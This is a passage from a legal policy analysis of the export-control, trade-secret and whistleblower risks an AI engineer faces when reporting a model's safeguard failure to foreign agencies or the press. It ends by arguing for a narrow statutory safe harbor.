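The export analysis changes if the engineer writes to a foreign authority, because emailing a file to London is an export no matter who opens it. The rules do not exempt a recipient just because it is a safety agency.

The memo still needs no license, but the transcript needs one unless an exception applies. The exception for official biodefense work might cover the British government's AI Security Institute, but she would have to show that her unsolicited report met the exception's conditions.

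She would also lose most of her other protection. SB 53 and the trade-secret immunity do not list foreign officials. Grassley's bill covers "a regulatory or law enforcement agency", and a court would probably assume that Congress meant American agencies. Because the phrase does not include the word "federal", a worker could argue that it covers the European Commission's AI Office, which regulates AI models. That argument would be even weaker for the British institute, which is not a regulator.

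Reporting to a foreign government also creates a risk she would not face with a newspaper. Economic espionage includes passing on a trade secret without authorization, knowing that the offense will benefit a foreign government. Suppose she sends the institute an unpublished design for the model's safeguards so it can find the flaw. A prosecutor could argue that the British government benefits from getting the design. In the Ding case, Judge Chhabria accepted that the benefit need not be economic, and the statute makes no exception for allies. Prosecutors would probably be reluctant to bring such a case against someone reporting a danger.

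A safer course is to give the transcript to an American agency and ask it to share the findings with its foreign counterpart. The agency can decide what to send and send it under the government's authority. This helps little if the engineer went abroad because American officials had ignored her.

### The newspaper in London

None of the three measures covers a report to the press, so the company could fire her for it and sue her for breaking her confidentiality agreement. The company might also bring a civil trade-secret claim. Many press sources are protected from a criminal trade-secret charge because they did not intend to benefit anyone economically, but a civil claim does not require that intent. If she worked with colleagues to expose dangerous working conditions, federal labor law might help, but a model's answers about ricin have little to do with her working conditions.

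Her earlier reports would remain protected, and she could still argue that the company really fired her for going to the agency. The company would answer that it would have fired her for the newspaper leak alone. That would often be true, and the leak would be good evidence for the company.

She risks an export charge by sending the transcript to London without a license. She could argue that she did not know it was unlawful, and she might raise a First Amendment defense. Neither argument depends on her being a whistleblower. Her first two reports could even hurt her, for example if the agency had replied that the attachment appeared to be export-controlled.

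She might try the defense of necessity, which can excuse a crime committed to prevent a greater and imminent harm. It fits her case poorly because a defendant generally cannot use it if she had a reasonable legal alternative, and she could have sent the newspaper the memo without the transcript.

### Rewards for tips

The Treasury Department's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) runs a whistleblower program that pays for tips about violations of money laundering, sanctions and some other national security rules. According to Debevoise's *FinCEN Proposes Whistleblower Program to Encourage Tips on Anti-Money Laundering* (2026), the program does not cover violations of Commerce's export controls. The engineer who reported a hidden safety failure would therefore get no reward from it, though someone who reported a chip sale that also broke US sanctions might earn one for the sanctions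 case.

FinCEN proposed detailed rules for its whistleblower program on 1 April 2026 but appears not to have finalized them by early December. It will start paying awards only once the rules are final. Covington's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Implement Its Whistleblower Program* (2026) notes that FinCEN had taken tips since May 2021 without announcing any awards. A tipster can qualify for an award only if enforcement produces more than $1 million in penalties.

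The proposal would let FinCEN share tips with BIS and foreign law enforcement, according to Mayer Brown (2026). A tip could therefore start an export investigation even though it earned no reward. A tipster would be wise to leave controlled files out of the first report and offer them later to a named American official.

### The case for a safe harbor

Congress could change export law itself, either by letting a defendant argue that a disclosure served the public interest or by exempting certain reports in advance. An exemption, or safe harbor, would be more useful to an engineer because she could check its conditions before sending anything. With a public-interest defense, she would not know whether her disclosure was protected until a jury decided.

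The main argument for either is that uncertainty silences people whose disclosures would be legal. Most evidence of misconduct is not controlled, but a worker may not know that, and a company can add to her doubt by stamping every safety memo "export controlled". AI companies have used legal pressure on departing staff before. According to Sayidali and colleagues, Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI equity in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. A threat of prison would presumably discourage even more people from speaking.

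Technical details sometimes matter to the public too. Experts may not believe that a safeguard has failed until they see how it failed, and the best independent expert may be foreign. The engineer can't easily get a license to consult that expert without help from the employer she is accusing.

Congress has already protected some disclosures of sensitive information to reporters. In 2003 Robert MacLean, a federal air marshal, told a journalist that his agency was canceling missions from Las Vegas that required an overnight hotel stay. The agency later fired him, but in 2015 the Supreme Court held that the whistleblower law for federal employees covered him. That law excludes disclosures "specifically prohibited by law", but only a regulation had prohibited his. The case concerned his firing rather than a criminal charge, and the law does not cover employees of private companies. Canada goes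 further by giving some people charged with revealing official secrets a public-interest defense, though they must normally have tried official channels first.

Supporters of Grassley's bill say whistleblowers help national security. In a statement published by the Office of Senator Coons (2025), Brad Carson of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation says employees know firsthand about practices that may endanger national security. A worker who reports poor protection of model weights could prevent a theft that export controls would only punish afterward. But this is a stronger argument for protecting reports to the government than for sending the weights or the ricin steps abroad.

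The strongest security objection to the defense is that a good motive does not make a dangerous file less dangerous. If a newspaper's server leaks the steps for making ricin, nobody can recall them. An AI engineer also may not know which detail a foreign weapons program lacks, so she could cause serious harm while trying to prevent it. Spies might also abuse the defense, for instance by claiming that a military research institute was a safety agency.

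Security officials can add that she already has a legal way to report the whole transcript, since an American official can read it without a license. That is a good answer when officials are willing to act, but much less convincing if the government approved the model, depends on the company or wants the failure kept quiet.

A narrow safe harbor could meet most of these objections. Commerce could state in the EAR that "technology" does not include a report that a safeguard failed, how serious the failure was or who concealed it. Congress could also protect someone who sends controlled material to an American agency or committee if a foreign employee there unexpectedly opens it. Commerce could run a secure channel for reports to named regulators in allied countries and decide within a fixed number of days whether to forward the technical attachments.

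None of this should protect someone who sends a newspaper instructions for making ricin. A flaw in a widely used model is a harder case if officials refuse to acknowledge it and nobody can explain it without revealing controlled details. A court could review the file privately and authorize a limited release, but the model might stay in use while the judge decided.
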